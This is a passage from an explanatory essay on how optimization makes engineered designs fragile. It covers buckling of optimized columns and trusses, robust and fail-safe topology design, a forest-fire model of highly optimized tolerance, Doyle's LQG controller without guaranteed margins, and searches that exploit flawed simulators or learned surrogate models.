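where ξ is the column's width divided by its length and η is the steel's yield strength divided by its elastic stiffness. When the crushing and buckling loads coincide, ξ/η equals 4/ξ. For a column whose width is a twentieth of its length, that is 80, so a is about 2,133 and S about 24. A tilt of 0.001 radian, or one millimetre per metre, then costs 24 per cent of the strength. For a stockier column, with a width of a tenth of its length, the loss is 15 per cent.

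Koiter's law is exact only for very small flaws, and solving the column's equation numerically gives losses of about 20 and 14 per cent instead. But including the axial force's effect on bending strength makes the column weaker. If the column did not yield, it would carry slightly more load as it leaned after buckling, like the pole that leans only to the north. When Kouhia and colleagues minimized cost and imperfection sensitivity together, the optimal column always used the weakest steel allowed, which made it stockier.

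### Dangers of structural optimization

In the early 1970s the British engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt turned these ideas into a general warning, notably in their paper *Dangers of structural optimization*. They argued that optimization tends to make buckling modes coincide, and that coincident modes often interact, which makes the structure highly sensitive to flaws. A design that is optimal in theory may therefore lose much of its advantage once built. Hunt wrote in 1973 that optimization leads almost inevitably to designs that fail in the notorious manner of thin elastic shells.

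One of their examples was a flat plate stiffened by ribs. Such a plate can bow as a whole, or its parts can buckle locally between the ribs or in the ribs themselves. *Shock-Sensitivity in Shell-Like Structures* (2015) gives the energy of two interacting modes with amplitudes x and y in the form

V = Ax³ + Bxy² − p(Cx² + Dy²) + Ex₀x + Fy₀y

Here p is the load, x₀ and y₀ are the flaws in the shape of each mode, and the capital letters are constants. Like the mixed term for the pole, Bxy² is zero unless both modes are present. Because the powers of x and y in this term add up to three instead of four, the loss of strength grows as the square root of the size of the flaw.

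Thompson and Hunt also studied lattice columns, which can bow as a whole while their individual bars buckle. The two modes reinforce each other. A buckled bar is much less stiff, so the column bows more easily, and bowing puts more compression on the bars on the inner side of the curve. In a column optimized for simultaneous buckling, those bars have no spare strength to take the extra force.

Peek and Triantafyllidis worked out how such a process spreads through a whole truss. Their method calculates how the buckling of each bar changes the force in every other bar, then finds the combination of buckled bars that makes the load drop fastest. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical as bars are added (20 bars have more than a million), so they turned the search into a minimization problem. Its solution also gives the most damaging pattern of flaws. When individual bars buckle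 before the structure as a whole, the flaws that matter most are slightly curved bars and joints that transmit force off-centre. These reduce strength in proportion to the two-thirds power of the flaw's size. Misplaced joints and bars of slightly wrong length have a smaller effect, at most proportional to the error when errors are small. Checking only the positions of the joints would therefore miss the more dangerous flaws.

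### The Bucharest dome

In 1963 a lattice dome spanning 307 feet (94 metres) collapsed in Bucharest under snow. Peek and Triantafyllidis report that it failed at an estimated 40 per cent of the theoretical buckling load for a perfect dome. *Membrane Forces and Buckling in Reticulated Shells* (1965) uses a different baseline, the buckling load the designers had expected. Its analysis treats the lattice as a kind of continuous shell and gives a buckling load about a fifth of that figure, within 10 per cent of the load at which the dome failed.

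If both figures are right, the designers had overestimated the strength of even a perfect dome by a factor of about two, and the remaining shortfall came from flaws or other differences from the ideal dome, such as uneven snow. The collapse is good evidence that a lattice dome can fail far below its theoretical strength. It is weaker evidence about optimization, because a twofold error in the calculation would also have endangered a dome with well-separated modes.

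### Loads that follow the column

The most extreme losses come from columns under a *follower load*, which turns with the structure it pushes on, as the thrust of a rocket engine does. In Beck's column, a standard problem, the base is clamped, the top is free, and the force always points along the column's axis at the top. When the force is too large, the column flutters, swinging back and forth with growing amplitude.

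Designers can raise a column's critical load by moving material along its length without changing its total mass. Bogacz and Frischmuth (2017), in *On optimality of column geometry*, note that shape optimization has produced gains of more than eightfold over a uniform column, but that the resulting designs were not robust. They discovered this by accident when they stored an optimized column's profile with about 7 significant digits instead of about 16 and its critical load dropped severely.

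Flutter begins when two of the column's vibration frequencies merge. On a graph of load against frequency, optimization raises and narrows the curve that sets the critical load until it nearly touches a neighbouring curve. A tiny change in the column can then make the curves connect differently, so that the critical load drops abruptly to a much lower value and the column flutters in a different mode at a different frequency. Koiter's law doesn't describe this behaviour, because under that law the loss shrinks to zero as the flaw does, while here an arbitrarily small change can cause a large drop.

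To remedy this, Bogacz and Frischmuth scored each shape by the lowest critical load among all similar shapes. Calculating that exactly would take too long, so they tried a number of random changes and used the worst result. In their units, a uniform column becomes unstable at a load of about 20, and the robust design at about 100. The robust design gave up some of the advertised gain but tolerated changes of up to 5 per cent in its profile. That tolerance is an estimate, because a random sample can miss the worst case.

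### Designs optimized with their flaws included

Ferrari and Sigmund tested in simulation whether adding a buckling limit is enough to make an optimized structure safe. They started with a tall rectangular lattice of 1,504 bars under a load at the top. The program minimized *compliance*, the work a load does in deforming a structure, using up to a quarter of the full volume of material. Low compliance means high stiffness. They then added a sideways push of a thousandth of the main load, which the optimization had not included.

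The original lattice, with equal bars, carried more than its predicted buckling load. Of two trusses optimized with a buckling limit, one failed at 90 per cent of its predicted load and the other, which had the stricter limit, at 88 per cent. The bars at the foot of the second truss slipped out of line, and it suddenly gave way. When Ferrari and Sigmund modelled the joints as rigid, so that the bars could also resist bending, the shortfall was only about 1 to 2 per cent.

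They then required the structure to hold its strength after buckling begins, by limiting the slope and curvature of its load curve at that point. The new truss spread its material over more bars and carried at least 7 per cent more than its predicted buckling load. That prediction was nearly twice the one for the better of the two earlier trusses. But the new truss's compliance was about 20 per cent higher than that of the stiffest truss, or 37 per cent higher with rigid joints.

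The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coincident modes, because the optimizer also left small asymmetries in the trusses. Optimization also doesn't always increase the shortfall. In a right-angled frame that Ferrari and Sigmund also studied, the original design failed 13 per cent below its predicted load, while the version optimized with a buckling limit failed about 10 per cent below.

A study of shallow domes gives further reason for caution about the thesis. In *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025) added random errors to the shape of a 24-strut dome and calculated the average and standard deviation of its buckling load. They then redistributed the material in three ways, to maximize the average, to minimize the standard deviation, and to balance the two.

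| Design | Average buckling load | Standard deviation | Average minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15,761 | 3,232 | 9,298 |
| Highest average | 22,728 | 4,760 | 13,208 |
| Balanced | 17,319 | 3,167 | 10,985 |
| Lowest deviation | 11,056 | 1,901 | 7,254 |

Maximizing the average increased the scatter in proportion, so the standard deviation stayed at about 21 per cent of the average. The balanced design had a higher average and less scatter than the original, but the design with the highest average is still stronger than the balanced one when each is two standard deviations below its own average. A larger dome of 156 struts gave similar results. The model did not allow individual struts to buckle, so it left out the interaction between the buckling of single bars and of the whole structure, which makes lattice columns dangerous.

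In *Robust sizing optimization of stiffened panels subject to geometric imperfections*, Steltner, Kriegesmann and Pedersen used flaws measured on eight real panels. They optimized the thickness of a curved, ribbed panel twice, once for the average flaw and once for a random range of flaws, and then simulated 250 flawed versions of each design. The table gives the average buckling load and its standard deviation in kilonewtons.

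| What the optimizer could vary | Optimized for the average flaw | Optimized for random flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of every element | 143 ± 29 | 168 ± 13 |
| 130 groups of elements | 135 ± 24 | 158 ± 6 |
| 70 groups, arranged symmetrically | 128 ± 20 | 119 ± 14 |

In the top two rows, including random flaws made the panel both stronger and more consistent. Part of this gain arose because the ordinary search, which optimized for the average flaw, missed the best design even for that flaw. When every element could vary, its panel buckled at 170 kilonewtons with the average flaw, while the robust panel reached 198. Steltner and colleagues think the random flaws smoothed away many poor local optima where the search would otherwise have stopped. In the symmetric case, the robust search seems to have stopped at a poor local optimum too.

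Changing the shape of a shell can also remove most of its sensitivity to imperfections. Engineers at the California Institute of Technology gave cylindrical shells a wavy wall instead of a round one. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the waves and scored each shape by the strength of both a perfect and a flawed version. The engineers built some of these shells from composite material, measured their flaws and compressed them until they buckled. The tests confirmed that the shells were insensitive to imperfections, and they were more efficient for their mass than even a perfect round cylinder. In this case, the sensitivity came from the round shape, and the optimizer could remove it because the objective included a flawed shell.

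*Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel*, which Hunt later wrote with Lillico, Butler and colleagues, describes an optimized panel designed to keep its failure modes separate. The skin buckles locally first, and the panel still has strength in reserve. Aircraft designers already accept some skin buckling between the ribs because it hardly reduces a panel's overall strength.

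### When coincidence does little harm

Coincident modes are dangerous only if they interact in a way that weakens the structure. A round, elastic pole clamped at its foot buckles equally easily to the north and to the east, so it too has two coincident modes. But a lean to the north-east is no different from a lean to the north, and the pole remains stable in every direction. The springs of the pole on two springs, however, resist a large diagonal lean less well than a lean straight towards one of them.

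Hutchinson and He found another harmless case in their foam-filled cylinders. Engineers usually multiply the theoretical buckling load of a thin cylinder by a *knockdown factor*, which can be as low as a quarter or a fifth, to allow for flaws. The optimized cylinders generally did not need an even lower factor, although without flaws they would buckle and yield at the same load. A flawed cylinder buckles at such a low load that the stress in its sheets is usually still below the yield point, so the two modes no longer coincide. Hutchinson and He studied mainly flaws that run evenly around the cylinder, and other patterns might give a different result.

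Even when the modes interact badly, the coincident design can still be the strongest available. Suppose the designer of the pole on two springs makes one spring 5 per cent weaker and the other 5 per cent stiffer, keeping the total the same. With a tilt of 0.01 radian in each direction, the pole now carries 92.8 per cent of the ideal load for equal springs, compared with 93.8 per cent when the springs are equal. But the equal-spring pole falls about 6 per cent short of its calculated buckling load, while the unequal-spring pole falls only about 2 per cent short of its own. An engineer who has tested the equal-spring pole with realistic flaws can safely use its extra strength, but one who relies on the calculated buckling load will overestimate its margin.

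## Structures and systems that tolerate only the conditions on the list

The pole on two springs loses a few per cent of its strength when it starts slightly out of line, but it still resists a push from any side. An optimized structure may not resist pushes from some directions, because optimization removes every part that does nothing under the specified loads. Such a structure can be as stiff as possible under its specified load and still give way under a very small load from another direction.

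### Why idle bars disappear

Topology optimization of a lattice usually starts from a *ground structure*, a grid of joints and all the bars that might connect them. The program divides a fixed volume of metal among these candidate bars to minimize compliance. Any bar that gets no metal is left out of the finished design, so choosing the bar sizes also determines the layout.

Take a truss with just enough bars to hold its load. The need for balance at every joint then determines the force in each bar, however thick the bar is. If bar i has length Lᵢ, volume Vᵢ and force Fᵢ, and E is the stiffness of the metal, the compliance is

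(F₁L₁)² / (EV₁) + (F₂L₂)² / (EV₂) + …

This sum is smallest when each bar's volume is proportional to its force times its length. A bar that carries twice the force over the same length gets twice the metal, and a bar that carries no force gets none.

Most ground structures have far more bars than they need, so the program must also select which ones will carry force. For a single load, this selection is a linear program that minimizes the total of force times length while balancing the load at every free joint. As with the cargo plane, there is always an optimum at a corner, where the number of bars in use is at most the number of balance equations (two for each free joint in a flat truss). A truss needs at least that many bars to resist loads from every direction, so this optimum is at best just barely rigid and often has too few bars to be rigid at all.

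### A truss for exactly one load

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997), in *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, give an example with six joints in two rows of three. A wall holds the first joint in each row, and forces of equal size act on the other four. The optimal truss has five bars. Three contain 25 per cent of the metal each, and the other two contain 12.5 per cent each. Its compliance is 16.000, the lowest possible.

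A single horizontal bar holds one of the outer joints, and the stated load pushes that joint straight along the bar. Any force in another direction, however small, swings the bar around its other end, so the compliance is infinite. The four free joints can each move in two directions, and five bars can't prevent all eight independent movements.

To repair the truss, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski added a stray load, a tenth as large as the main one, in each of the seven other independent directions. They then minimized the worst compliance over a rounded set of combinations of all eight loads. The new truss has eight bars. Its compliance is at most 17.400 over the whole set, and they report 16.148 under the original load, 0.9 per cent more than before.

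The second figure seems slightly too low. The three new bars hold 3.46 per cent of the metal and carry no force under the original load, since the other five already balance it. The remaining 96.54 per cent can't achieve a compliance below 16 / 0.9654, or about 16.57. The bar sizes in the paper imply 16.58, so the repair raises compliance by about 3.6 per cent. That is still a small increase, given that the truss would otherwise collapse.

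A larger example is a *console*, a bracket that sticks out from a wall. The ground structure has 81 joints and 2,040 candidate bars, and the load pulls down at the middle of the free end. If the optimal design's compliance under this load is 1, a stray load only 0.5 per cent as large, applied at the worst joint, produces a compliance of more than 8.4. Compliance is force times movement, so the stray load moves its joint at least 1,680 times as far as the main load moves its own. (The calculation assumes small movements, so a real console would simply fold.)

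Ben-Tal and Nemirovski kept the 12 joints that the optimal console used, allowed a bar between any two of them, and optimized again with stray loads of up to 10 per cent of the main one. Compliance under the main load rose by 0.24 per cent, and compliance across the wider set of loads was at most 1.03.

### What a longer list costs

The repair sometimes sacrifices more performance. The same paper covers truncated pyramids with three, four or five sides, whose top joints carry nearly horizontal forces that twist the structure. It considers two versions, one in which all the forces act together as a single load and one in which they act one at a time, as several listed loads. The table shows the worst compliance relative to that of the ordinary design under its listed loads, which is set to 1. The wider set includes stray loads of up to 30 per cent.

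| Pyramid | Ordinary design, wider set | Robust design, listed loads | Robust design, wider set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sides, one load | 67.8 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 4 sides, one load | 109.9 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 5 sides, one load | 24.6 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 3 sides, several loads | 1.27 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 sides, several loads | 37.7 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 5 sides, several loads | 1.69 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

With one load, making the structure robust barely increases its compliance under that load. The ordinary three-sided pyramid already has bars around its top, but they contain only 0.0012 per cent of the metal. Raising that to about 0.1 per cent makes the structure stable. With several loads, robustness increases compliance under the listed loads by 9, 29 and 56 per cent for three, four and five sides. The increase is probably worthwhile for four sides, where the worst compliance falls from 37.7 to 1.29.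 For five sides, the worst case falls by only about 8 per cent, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found it hard to say which design was better. As a compromise, they suggested working out the best achievable worst case, allowing the design to be perhaps 10 per cent worse than that, and minimizing compliance under the listed loads within this limit.

Engineers in industry already add loads to the list by hand. Kočvara (2013), in *On Robustness Criteria and Robust Topology Optimization with Uncertain Loads*, quotes one whose company always tilts the loads by up to 30 degrees when it uses commercial topology software. Kočvara automated this with a program that optimizes the structure, finds the tilt that harms it most, adds the tilted load to the list and optimizes again, repeating these steps until no permitted tilt raises the compliance by more than 5 per cent above the worst listed case.

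In the simplest example, the load pulls horizontally and the best structure is one horizontal bar. When the program added an upward-tilted load to the list, the new truss handled it well, but a downward tilt still raised its compliance to 2.25 times the planned value. Adding the downward tilt too made the truss robust, but also 38 per cent more compliant under the original load. In three larger examples, this increase was 1.5, 16 and 31 per cent. The truss with the smallest increase was long and slender. It is robust only in the sense that the specification now includes its weakness under tilted loads, which still make it about ten times as compliant as a straight load does.

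The bars that keep a structure stable can be so thin that they look like rounding errors. In *Global Optimization of Robust Truss Topology via Mixed Integer Semidefinite Programming*, Yonekura and Kanno (2009) optimized a truss with 22 candidate bars. The ordinary optimum, designed for one listed load, was unstable. A robust optimum with no minimum thickness contained a bar with a cross-section of 0.15 square centimetres, too thin to be practical. Optimization programs leave many such thin bars through rounding errors, and engineers usually delete every bar below some threshold. Here this also removed a diagonal bar that the truss needed, and without that bar the worst compliance becomes very large. When they required every bar either to have at least 10 square centimetres or to be absent, the robust truss had a worst compliance of 6.55, about 3 per cent above the unstable truss's 6.35 under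 its one listed load.

They also found that the method used to repair the console has a drawback, because it keeps the joints of the ordinary optimum. In a truss with 51 candidate bars, that method gave a worst-case compliance of 6.32, while a search that could choose its own joints reached 6.06 by using one more joint. A design optimized for a single load may therefore be a poor starting point for a robust one.

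### When a bar breaks

Designing for a longer list of loads doesn't protect a structure against losing a part. The robust truss with six joints has eight bars to prevent eight movements, so it has none to spare. If any bar breaks, some joint can move freely. If one of the five thick bars breaks, the truss can't carry even its original load.

*Fail-safe* design adds damage to the list of conditions a structure must withstand. *Fail-safe optimization of viscous dampers for seismic retrofitting* (2020) explains that a structure should survive its normal loads after a member has failed completely or partly. For a truss, the program computes the compliance with each bar removed in turn and minimizes the largest value.

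The extra material needed to survive the loss of one part depends on how many parts share the load. Suppose n identical rods hang side by side and hold up a weight. If one breaks, each of the others must carry n/(n − 1) times its previous share. Two rods must therefore contain twice as much metal as the intact structure needs, four rods a third more, and ten rods 11 per cent more. Many thin members thus need less metal than a few thick ones to survive a break. An ordinary search for minimum compliance does not favour them, because one rod and ten rods with the same total cross-section are equally stiff.

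Jansen and colleagues brought fail-safe design into topology optimization around 2014. They included local failures in the optimization and obtained designs that still performed satisfactorily after one feature had failed. According to the review of the field in *Extremal Structures with Embedded Pre-Failure Indicators* (2024), nearly all such work concerns fracture or yielding, and hardly anyone has studied overloads that cause no permanent damage.

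A fail-safe specification can also have gaps. *Simultaneous topology and fastener layout optimization of assemblies considering joint failure* (2020) describes a program that positioned the bolts or welds between two parts and allowed for the failure of any one of them. Without a minimum distance between joints, the program would place them in overlapping pairs. Each joint then had a perfect substitute in the model, but two real bolts can't occupy the same hole. With a minimum distance and four joints, the fail-safe assembly was less stiff than the ordinary one when both were intact, but it lost only a little stiffness after the worst single failure. The ordinary assembly left some of its joints unused, and after its worst single failure only one joint still carried load.

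Compliance is also a poor guide to how a structure will behave as it breaks. *Characterization of fracture in topology-optimized bio-inspired networks* (2019) compared networks modelled on the spongy inside of bone, all with the same proportion of material. Even networks optimized for the same mix of objectives could respond very differently, and the variation was greatest among those optimized mainly for compliance.

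### A forest planted for known sparks

The same kind of fragility appears in systems that carry no mechanical load. Carlson and Doyle show this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a simple model of a forest. Each site on a 32 by 32 grid either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one site. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring sites. The yield is the average fraction of sites that still hold a tree afterwards.

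Carlson and Doyle made sparks much more likely in one corner than elsewhere. Their distribution falls off so steeply that the opposite corner is more than 10²⁰ times less likely to receive one.

If someone plants trees at random on a grid, the yield rises with their density until about 59 per cent of the sites are full. Beyond that point most trees in a large forest form one connected mass, a single spark can burn nearly all of it, and the yield falls. Carlson and Doyle instead started with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield. This rule produced compact patches of trees with unbroken lines of empty sites between them, and yields above 0.9.

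Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derive how large the patches should be. They treat the forest as a continuous area. Where sparks have a density p and the patches have an area s, fire destroys an expected ps for each unit of area, while the firebreaks take up an amount proportional to 1/√s. The sum of the two losses is smallest when

s = (k / p)^(2/3)

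where k depends on the width of a firebreak and the shape of the patches. If sparks are a thousand times rarer in some region, the patches there should be a hundred times larger.

This is a sensible use of firebreaks as long as the sparks fall where the forester expects. Suppose 999 sparks in a thousand land in the eastern half of a forest. The forester makes each eastern patch 0.1 per cent of the whole forest and each western patch 10 per cent. A fire then burns 0.11 per cent of the forest on average. If sparks start to fall evenly over both halves, the average rises to 5 per cent, 46 times as much. Carlson and Doyle report a similar effect in their model. When sparks fall evenly on a forest optimized for a concentrated distribution, fires become more frequent in proportion to their size. In a randomly planted forest, fire sizes don't depend on where the sparks fall.

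The optimized forest also depends on every site in its firebreaks staying empty. A single tree in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch. In the western half of the imagined forest, that would raise the loss from a fire from 10 to 20 per cent of the whole forest. Small changes of this kind do not change the distribution of fires in a random forest, although a random forest is far less productive.

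Carlson and Doyle call this mechanism *highly optimized tolerance*. They suggest that power grids, computer networks and living organisms share its main features: high performance, resistance to the disturbances that design or evolution has allowed for, and extreme sensitivity to others. The model supports this only by analogy, and they admit that it is hard to measure how much design contributes to the behaviour of such complicated systems. They also stress that the model does not represent forests realistically. Newman and colleagues point out that the frequency of large fires falls off much more slowly in real forests than in the model.

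### Paying to avoid the largest fires

A forester who maximizes the average yield accepts an occasional disaster, even when the firebreaks are perfect and the sparks fall as predicted. Newman and colleagues therefore replaced the yield with a measure that penalizes large losses more heavily. If a fire burns a fraction s of the forest, the forester's utility is

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

When α is 1, maximizing the average utility is the same as maximizing the yield. Lower values of α make the forester more cautious, and when α is negative, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. With an α of −5, losing half the forest is about 45 times as bad as losing a tenth of it, although only five times as many trees burn.

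The cautious forester makes the largest patches smaller, and very large fires become rare. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield was 0.904 without caution, 0.900 with an α of −3 and 0.888 with an α of −5. Avoiding disasters therefore reduced the yield by less than 2 per cent, though Newman and colleagues warn that the reduction could be larger in other models.

They also conjecture that smaller patches would limit the damage from gaps in the firebreaks or from sparks in unexpected places. They did not test this, but their formulas allow a rough check for the forest with two halves. If α is −5 and the eastern patches stay the same size, each western patch shrinks from 10 per cent of the forest to about 7.4 per cent. When sparks are spread evenly, the average fire then burns 3.7 per cent of the forest instead of 5. The smaller patches reduce the damage, but the forest is still far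 more vulnerable to a change in the pattern of sparks than to the fires it was designed for.

### A controller with no guaranteed margin

Doyle had found an earlier case in control engineering. A feedback controller, such as an autopilot, measures what a machine is doing and sends it corrections. Its designer needs a model of the machine's *gain*, which is how strongly the machine responds to a command. The gain margin is the range of errors in the modeled gain that the controller can tolerate before its corrections make the machine's movements grow without limit.

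By the 1970s engineers could compute optimal controllers for machines that follow linear equations. The designer chooses a penalty that adds up the squares of the unwanted movements and of the control effort, then computes the controller with the lowest average penalty. If the controller can measure the machine's complete state, such as every position and speed, the optimal design automatically has a generous stability margin. The system stays stable as long as the real gain is at least half the assumed value, however large it is.

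Sensors usually measure only part of the state, and with some noise. The controller then needs a *Kalman filter*, which combines the measurements with the model to give the best estimate of the rest. The controller and filter together are called *LQG*, for linear equations, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. LQG is optimal for the stated noise, and engineers wondered whether it kept some of the margin. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed margins.

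The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, x₁ and x₂. Left alone, they change at these rates:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + mu + w

Here u is the controller's command, w is random noise of intensity σ, and m is the real gain, which the designer assumes to be 1. The sensor measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1. The designer chooses q and then the controller that minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

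The optimal controller multiplies the estimated sum of x₁ and x₂ by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and its filter corrects both estimates by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) times the error in the predicted measurement. The system can be stable only if two quantities are positive:

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

The first condition fails when m exceeds 1 + 1/(df), and the second when m is below 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df). As q and σ grow, f and d also grow, and both limits approach 1. If q and σ are both 1, a gain 5.6 per cent too high makes the system unstable. If they are both 1,000, an excess of 0.09 per cent is enough, and if they are both a million, 0.0001 per cent is enough. Since f and d are always at least 4, no choice of q and σ allows an excess of more than 6.25 per cent.

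Like the antenna with 40 rings, this design relies on large quantities that cancel. The terms df and m × df cancel completely only when m is 1, and any error in m leaves a remainder of that error times df.

Doyle's example shows that an optimal LQG controller can still be fragile, and he concluded that designers had to check the margin of each controller separately. He also noted that the margin shrinks when the design penalizes control effort only lightly or assumes large noise, although engineers had often thought of these choices as ways to make a controller less sensitive. The danger also arose in practical design work, where an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas.

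### Recovering the margin

Doyle suggested giving up some of the filter's optimality by designing it for noise that does not exist. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, developed this into a procedure that brings the feedback loop's behaviour, including its stability margin, as close as desired to that of a controller with complete measurements. Engineers later called the procedure *loop transfer recovery*.

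The fictitious noise has to enter at the right place, which is where the commands act. In Doyle's example the noise disturbs both variables equally, and increasing it destroys the margin. If the designer instead assumes that it disturbs only x₂, the variable that the command acts on, increasing it has the opposite effect. With q equal to 1, the results are:

| Design | Lowest stable gain | Highest stable gain |
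|---|---|---|
| Filter assumes noise of intensity 1 on x₂ | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Filter assumes noise of intensity 1,000,000 on x₂ | 0.52 | 6.05 |
| Complete measurements, no filter | 0.47 | no limit |

However, the filter is then no longer the best one for the real noise. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) describes loop transfer recovery as a pragmatic development, and Ursu and Toader show that it too can lose robustness.

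A controller that learns by trial and error can end up with the same weakness, even if nobody gives it the equations. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of Doyle's example in which the controller acts ten times a second. The optimal controller becomes unstable if the gain rises by 0.07 per cent or falls by 2 per cent. They then ran a simple learning search from 30,000 random starting points, calculating expected scores exactly to save time instead of estimating them from many trials. The best controller scored 8.3 per cent worse than the optimum and tolerated a gain increase of 1.1 per cent or a decrease of 3.7 per cent, still far too small a margin for a real machine. Randomly disturbing the commands during training widened the margin, and stronger disturbances widened it further but worsened the score.

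Fragility can also make a controller harder to learn. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a lower limit on how far a controller learned from a fixed set of recorded data must fall short of the optimum on average. The limit covers the worst case among machines very similar to the one being controlled, and it applies to every learning method that produces a controller of the standard linear kind. The limit is high when performance depends strongly on features of the machine that the data reveal poorly. A variant of Doyle's example has this property, so learning to control it well takes a lot of data. Lee and colleagues also note that some machines lack robustness under any controller. These machines need to be changed, for instance by adding a sensor.

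## Searching for designs against simulators and learned models

The trusses and controllers in the last section failed under conditions that nobody had listed, but the equations used to evaluate them were accurate for the listed conditions. Many searches use less reliable evaluation methods, such as a simulator, which approximates the physics and can contain bugs, or a machine-learned model fitted to past examples. A strong search can then return a design that scores well only because of errors in the simulator or model.

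### Bugs that improve the score

In the early 1990s, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims used evolutionary search to design simulated creatures that could swim. This kind of search keeps the candidates with the best scores, makes random changes to copies of them, and repeats. Sims's simulator calculated motion in small time steps, which was accurate enough for ordinary movements but let errors build up in very fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts so quickly that these errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

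*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects this story and many like it from the researchers involved. In another, Robert Feldt was evolving a system to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and the score penalized large forces on the aircraft and pilot. The search found designs whose braking force was too large for the program to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the program scored a force that would have destroyed the aircraft as if it were zero.

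These results were absurd enough for someone to notice. A search would exploit a simulator that overstates the lift of unusual wings by 3 per cent in the same way, but the winning wing would look sensible. The collection can't show how often searches produce either kind of result, since people remember and pass on the surprising cases.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

Testing every candidate on real hardware avoids simulator bugs, but it doesn't guarantee a design that works elsewhere. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes how Adrian Thompson used this method to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit evolved in a 10-by-10-cell corner of a chip whose internal wiring a computer could rearrange. It had no clock, the regular signal that digital designers normally use to keep components in step.

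After several thousand generations, the circuit did the job almost perfectly, but how it worked was hard to explain. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. Presumably they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or some other physical side effect. When he loaded the same design into a different part of the same chip, its performance dropped. It worked well over the range of about ten degrees Celsius that the chip was exposed to during the search, but deteriorated outside it.

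The score was accurate this time, but only for one corner of one chip in one laboratory. Like the truss that could bear only one load, the circuit relied on the conditions that had stayed constant during the search.

### Fitting a model and climbing it

Tests and detailed simulations are slow, so engineers often replace them with a *surrogate*, a fast model that approximates their results. In *HFORD*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed tiny inductors for millimetre-wave radio chips. An evolutionary search that called an electromagnetic simulator took 29 hours to design one. Their learned models produced a comparable inductor in about two minutes, not counting the 5,000 simulations needed to train them.

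In *offline* design, the engineer has only a file of past designs with their measured results, and can't test anything new until the search is over. Suppose a fan moves 6x − x² cubic metres of air per minute, where x is the pitch of its blades in tens of degrees. The engineer doesn't know this formula and has only a file of three fans, with pitches of 0, 10 and 20 degrees, which move 0, 5 and 8 cubic metres per minute.

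First the engineer fits a surrogate to the file. The best straight line is

predicted flow = 0.33 + 4x

and it fits well. Its R², the usual measure of accuracy, is 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The engineer then starts from the best past fan and climbs the prediction:

new x = old x + step size × slope of the prediction at the old x

If a step would leave the permitted range, the search goes back to the edge of the range. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method in the same two stages.

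The line's slope is 4 everywhere, so the search keeps increasing the pitch until it reaches the largest permitted value. If that is 60 degrees, the predicted flow is 24.3, but a real fan with that pitch moves no air. The best design has a pitch of 30 degrees and a flow of 9.

A neural network is more flexible than a straight line, but that only partly helps. The file has no data beyond 20 degrees to correct the network's curve, so its shape there depends on how the network was built and trained. A design with 60 variables can also fall outside the data in far more ways than a fan with one.

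### Conservative models and Design-Bench

An early remedy was to make the surrogate pessimistic in the places where a search would go. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues introduced *conservative objective models* in 2021. During training, the program climbs the surrogate from the past designs to see where it leads, and then trains the surrogate to minimize

average squared error on past designs + α × (average prediction at the designs reached by climbing − average prediction at past designs)

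The second term lowers predictions at the designs the search reaches and raises them at those in the file, and α sets how strongly. For the fan, this would bend the curve downwards somewhere after 20 degrees. It would do this even if steeper blades were better, so the method gives up some real improvements to avoid false ones.

The following year Trabucco and colleagues published Design-Bench, a set of test problems that researchers still use to compare offline methods. Each method proposes 128 designs, and the benchmark reports the true score of the best one, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the worst and best scores in a larger hidden dataset. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 methods on five of the problems. The table gives some of its results, and the last row comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose method is described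 below.

| Method | Ant robot | D'Kitty robot | Superconductor | DNA, length 8 | DNA, length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best past design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
| Plain climbing | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Conservative models | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 |
| Learned search paths (Qian) | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 |
| Distribution-aware ranking (Lyu) | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.506 | 0.988 | 0.686 |

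On the Ant problem, where the goal is to design the body shape of a walking robot, plain climbing did worse than copying the best design in the dataset. Taking the lowest prediction from several networks raised the score only from 0.273 to 0.282, perhaps because networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes on designs unlike those in it. Conservative models more than tripled the score.

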